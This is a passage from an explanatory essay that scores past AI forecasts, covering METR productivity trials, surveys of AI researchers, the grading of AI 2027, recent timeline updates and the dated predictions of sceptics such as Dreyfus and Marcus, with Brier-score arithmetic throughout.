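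METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, suggested a benefit. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but some developers refused to work without AI, which probably made both estimates too low. Agents had improved a lot by late 2026, so neither trial is a good guide to their current effect.

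### Faster tasks and faster jobs

Even a large and reliable gain on some tasks may speed up a whole job only a little. If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast, that half takes 5% of the original time. The other half still takes 50%, so the job takes 55% as long as before and goes about 1.8 times as fast. The general formula is:

speed-up of the job = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times as fast that part becomes. With *s* = 10, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast if AI helps with 80% of it and 6.9 times as fast if it helps with 95%. With *p* = 0.5, the job could go at most twice as fast, even if AI made its half instant. As *s* grows, finding ways to use AI on the remaining work soon speeds up the job more than making AI faster at what it already does.

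The formula assumes that people keep doing the same job. They may instead do more of whatever has become easier, such as running experiments they would once have skipped. Those extra experiments have some value, but probably less than the ones the researchers would have chosen first.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of new software rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If coding had taken up 36% of the work, the formula would give a 30% overall gain from making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else. That share is plausible, but the match is weak evidence for the explanation because developers may also have written more code for each release.

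The lack of extra downloads is harder to interpret. Some of the additional software may not have been very useful, or people may not have had time to try more programs. A company's private tools could also save it money without anyone else downloading them.

Distrust can slow the adoption of AI even when its work is good. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that Claude Mythos Preview's record time horizon would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Such reluctance could delay AI's economic effects for years without showing up on any capability graph.

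OpenAI should face fewer of these obstacles, because its staff know the models well and have strong reasons to use them. iXBT reports that agent use there grew during 2026 from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous agent work as one workday. Its models' rate of improvement has changed much less. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the industry since late 2024.

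The two indexes use different mixes of benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own index, so even this small difference is uncertain. The benefits of more recent agent work may also appear only in models that OpenAI hasn't finished. The researchers' accounts suggest another reason for the modest effect. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though agents had helped carry them out. Some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas with the agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

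## How past forecasts and past scepticism have scored

Forecasts of AI progress go back to the 1950s, and enough of their deadlines have passed to partly show who has judged AI well over time. The figures on real work at OpenAI and Google cover only a few months, which is too short to show this.

Scoring a forecast requires a question with a deadline, a rule for deciding the answer and a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, meets the first two requirements. Each of its predictions names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and its editors never change the wording after publication. Of the 69 predictions they have graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right.

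The 48% score is hard to judge without probabilities, because a forecaster can get almost everything right by predicting only near-certainties, and 48% may show great skill if the predictions were long shots. The editors also do their own grading, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which Nguyen and Fithian used to compare curves, also works for human forecasts:

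score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. Suppose she believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she says 0%, it is 0.10, and if she says 30%, it is 0.13.

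In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers.

One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six, which was enough for gold. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

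| Forecaster | Probability | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone guessing | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One bad score is weak evidence, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But both groups also underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If these three forecasts and the earlier one are scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

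These averages are unfair to cautious forecasters because they include only advances that happened. Someone who gave every advance a 100% chance would score perfectly on these four questions and terribly on questions about advances that never came. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for instance. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

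Individual forecasters did no better than either of two very simple rules, assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat continuing the trend. This is some evidence for extrapolation, though many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which are easy to predict by continuing the trend.

### Deciding whether a forecast came true

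A bet on the same olympiad result shows how much the rule for deciding the outcome can matter. In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast has the better Brier score (0.71 against 0.85, where lower is better), but he didn't quite expect a gold either.

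Christiano had borrowed his definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, which required an open-source system. Neither Google's model nor OpenAI's was open source, so under a strict reading no AI had met the terms. Christiano commented on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he hoped to settle the bet on the simpler question of whether an AI built before the contest could get a gold, and by that rule Yudkowsky won.

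The market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest, had more careful rules. The AI had to work within the human time limits, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. Without such details, both sides can claim to have been right.

### The MATH contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, where the best model then scored 6.9%. Their central forecast for the top MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%, but a Google model called Minerva reached 50.3% just before the deadline.

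The forecasters had expected about that score in 2025, so on a four-year forecast it came three years early. Steinhardt had thought even their 2025 figure was surprisingly high. The forecasters were not generally hostile to AI, and money was at stake. They seem to have missed that researchers could get large gains quickly by training a big language model on mathematical text and letting it write out its working.

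### Predictions of human-level AI

Forecasters get feedback on short-range questions within a year or two, but they usually wait longer for feedback on predictions of human-level AI, where their record looks worse. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that expert predictions looked just like non-expert predictions and earlier failed ones.

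Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because of an error in building and reading a spreadsheet. Grace explained this in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but people still cite the study as proof that experts know nothing about AI timelines. In the corrected data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AGI researchers appear more optimistic than other AI researchers. A forecaster's age has almost no correlation with the predicted date (−0.017), which counts against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

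The sample also leans towards optimism because it is a collection of public statements, and people who make public statements about AI predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. This matters most for the early decades, because the dataset has only six predictions from before 1980. Those six were probably too early as a group. But a 1970s survey by the British researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, most of whom didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction.

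The "15 to 25 years" pattern also can't show that recent predictions will fail. Simon's 20-year forecast from 1965 failed, but a forecaster who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012, when the study came out, was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys avoid some of this bias because they ask researchers for predictions instead of relying on those who volunteer them in public. The research group AI Impacts has asked authors at leading AI conferences the same questions several times. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

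Another version of the question was about when machines could do every occupation. The table shows the year by which the chance of this reaches 50% in the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers' forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for every task also moved 13 years closer between two surveys 14 months apart. ChatGPT was released between them, and researchers evidently learned something about AI from it that they had not known from their own expertise.

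*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. Even so, some of the respondents' forecasts for nearer milestones were too late. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, but language models could do that by about 2023. They gave AI the same chance of driving a truck by 2027. A few driverless trucks were running in Texas in 2025, but only on limited routes, so that forecast may turn out to be about right.

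The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, whose views differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of the most famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

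In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Headlines tend to omit that condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts as a group gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, making it less likely than not. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

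The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect the panel's benchmark forecasts to be too low. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because people's short-range accuracy in the institute's tournament had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-range risks.

### The grading of AI 2027

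In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated numerical predictions for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The worst miss that is easy to check was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

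The overall grade of 65% depends a good deal on how the forecasters combined the results. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the grade. That is sensible, but computing power was mostly on schedule, so a plain average of the individual predictions gives a higher grade of 75%, and the median gives 84%.

An error in the original graph also affects the score. The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve its model should have produced. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging the forecasters by what they published, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

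Some of the other shortfall came from a changed estimate of the starting point. In a comment carried by Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that the low grade for AI's effect on research speed came mainly from revising the level, not the growth. Suppose a forecast has AI's speed-up of research rising from 1.2 to 1.6, and the later estimate for the end of the period is 1.3. Measured from 1.2, the gain is a quarter of what was predicted. If the forecasters now think the starting point was 1.1, the gain is half of what was predicted.

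In *AI 2027*, the takeoff to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the graded 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the pace estimate in August to between 70% and 90%, which would move the start to between March and October 2027. These dates assume that AI progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even though the scenario itself speeds up.

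*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another optimistic work, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, three were on track in mid-2026, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. "On track" is a generous grade, since a prediction can be on track until its deadline and then fail.

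### A forecast that moved twice

The *AI 2027* forecasters also moved their dates for the main milestones later, then earlier again. Lifland's median forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In January 2026, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed The Guardian's report of the delay under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon").

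The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" had become earlier again, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system whose developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for this had been about 2030. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

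Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They then used several methods to work out what would follow:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
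| Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of these dates would move later. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI itself would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.24.

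The earliest date in the table has another weakness. Lifland and colleagues' model simulates many possible futures, and their method discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. But a model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened may itself be wrong, in which case the surviving runs aren't a reliable guide either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They also said they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

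thezvi thinks they have gone somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028.

The forecast has a deadline and probabilities, so it should be possible to score, but two details could make that difficult. The forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so if a company pauses for three months and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, people will disagree about whether the forecast failed. The milestone's definition is also hard to test, because no company is likely to fire its human researchers just to settle the question. A survey such as OpenAI's, which asked staff how much headcount they would trade for coding agents, is probably the closest outsiders will get to a test.

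### Dreyfus on chess

In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, pointed out in his 1965 RAND report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that chess programs still couldn't play decent amateur chess and that one had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Two years later, Dreyfus himself lost to the MIT program Mac Hack, to the delight of AI researchers.

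Dreyfus was right about the dated claim, because no computer was anywhere near the world championship by 1968. His loss to the chess program Mac Hack doesn't change that. His opponents said he had claimed that computers would never play good chess, but he said he had only described the programs of the time. He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score him on the future of chess.

But Dreyfus's explanation can be checked, and it held up badly. He argued that strong players see which moves deserve attention without counting through the alternatives, and that programs that rely on counting would get stuck as the possibilities multiplied. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the reigning champion in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second. It played better than any human largely through the counting he thought was a dead end. He was closer to right about everyday common sense, which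 programs built from explicit rules never captured.

### Marcus's predictions and bets

Gary Marcus has put dates on more of his claims than most sceptics have, and he deserves credit for that.

| Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A first death publicly linked to a chatbot | 2023 | Right |
| No GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no massive advance | 2024 | Right about GPT-5; "massive" is vague |
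| No AGI | 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| Little or no profit from AI models | 2025 | Right |
| AI company valuations could well start to fall | 2025 | They rose, but he gave no probability |
| AI will not do eight of ten listed tasks | 2027 | Open |
| AI will not pass three of five tests of general intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | None | Too vague to score |

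This is a selection of his better-known claims, so the number of hits doesn't show how often he is right. Some of the hits were also easy, such as the forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Hardly anyone expected it to, and even the *AI 2027* scenario put it later. But the forecast about chatbots was specific, and it came true within months, when a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to one.

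Marcus correctly predicted that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 in 2024. But the reasoning models OpenAI introduced that year mattered more than the GPT-5 name, so someone who planned around his forecast would have badly misjudged where AI was heading.

OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in the spring of 2025 to $500 billion that October, the opposite direction to the one the claim suggested. But "could well" might mean a probability of 30% or 70%, which would give a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49.

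Two of Marcus's predictions are still open. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI wouldn't pass three of five tests by 2029, but Musk didn't accept. One test was cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted a later bet, which Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks require work at the level of a major literary prize or scientific discovery. Marcus could therefore win even if AI transforms most office work, and a win would mostly show that AI fell short of the highest human achievements.

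The claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, from the title of a 2022 essay, came with no deadline and no measure. Progress since then has been very fast by most of the measures now in use, but a defender can always say that the wall is still ahead. Ge and colleagues' S-curve was a better kind of scepticism because it put its midpoint in June 2025, so results from later models could prove it wrong.

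### Where each side goes wrong

Sceptics may underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise, while optimists may expect economic effects too early. The 2022 tournament and the MATH contest fit the first pattern. Carmakers' promises fit the second, as does the bet on driverless cars that Lee, the sceptic, won.

In two sets of forecasts for 2025, people who were thinking hard about fast AI progress overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* was too high on SWE-bench Verified and slightly too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 to predict that year's AI progress. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model scored 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

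"Economic effects" may be too broad a category. A company can start paying for a chatbot in an afternoon, so revenue can grow as fast as customers are willing to try it. A driverless taxi needs permits, vehicles, maps and insurance, and a single accident can stop the service. Forecasters may go wrong mainly when progress depends on many people outside the company that builds the technology. That would also fit the green technology forecasts. But this theory is based on these same cases, so they can't confirm it.

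The cases are far too few to settle the matter. If the forecasts for the tournament's four benchmark questions had each been equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would miss in the same direction one time in eight. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the same advances in language models drove all four results, and a forecaster who failed to foresee those advances in 2022 would have got all four wrong.

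Most of the forecasters also don't clearly belong to either side. The superforecasters who gave an olympiad gold a 2.3% chance weren't campaigning against AI, and the respondents to the 2025 survey included people with very different expectations. A more direct comparison will be possible at the end of 2027, when Lifland and colleagues' forecasts and Marcus's bet with Brundage both reach their deadlines.
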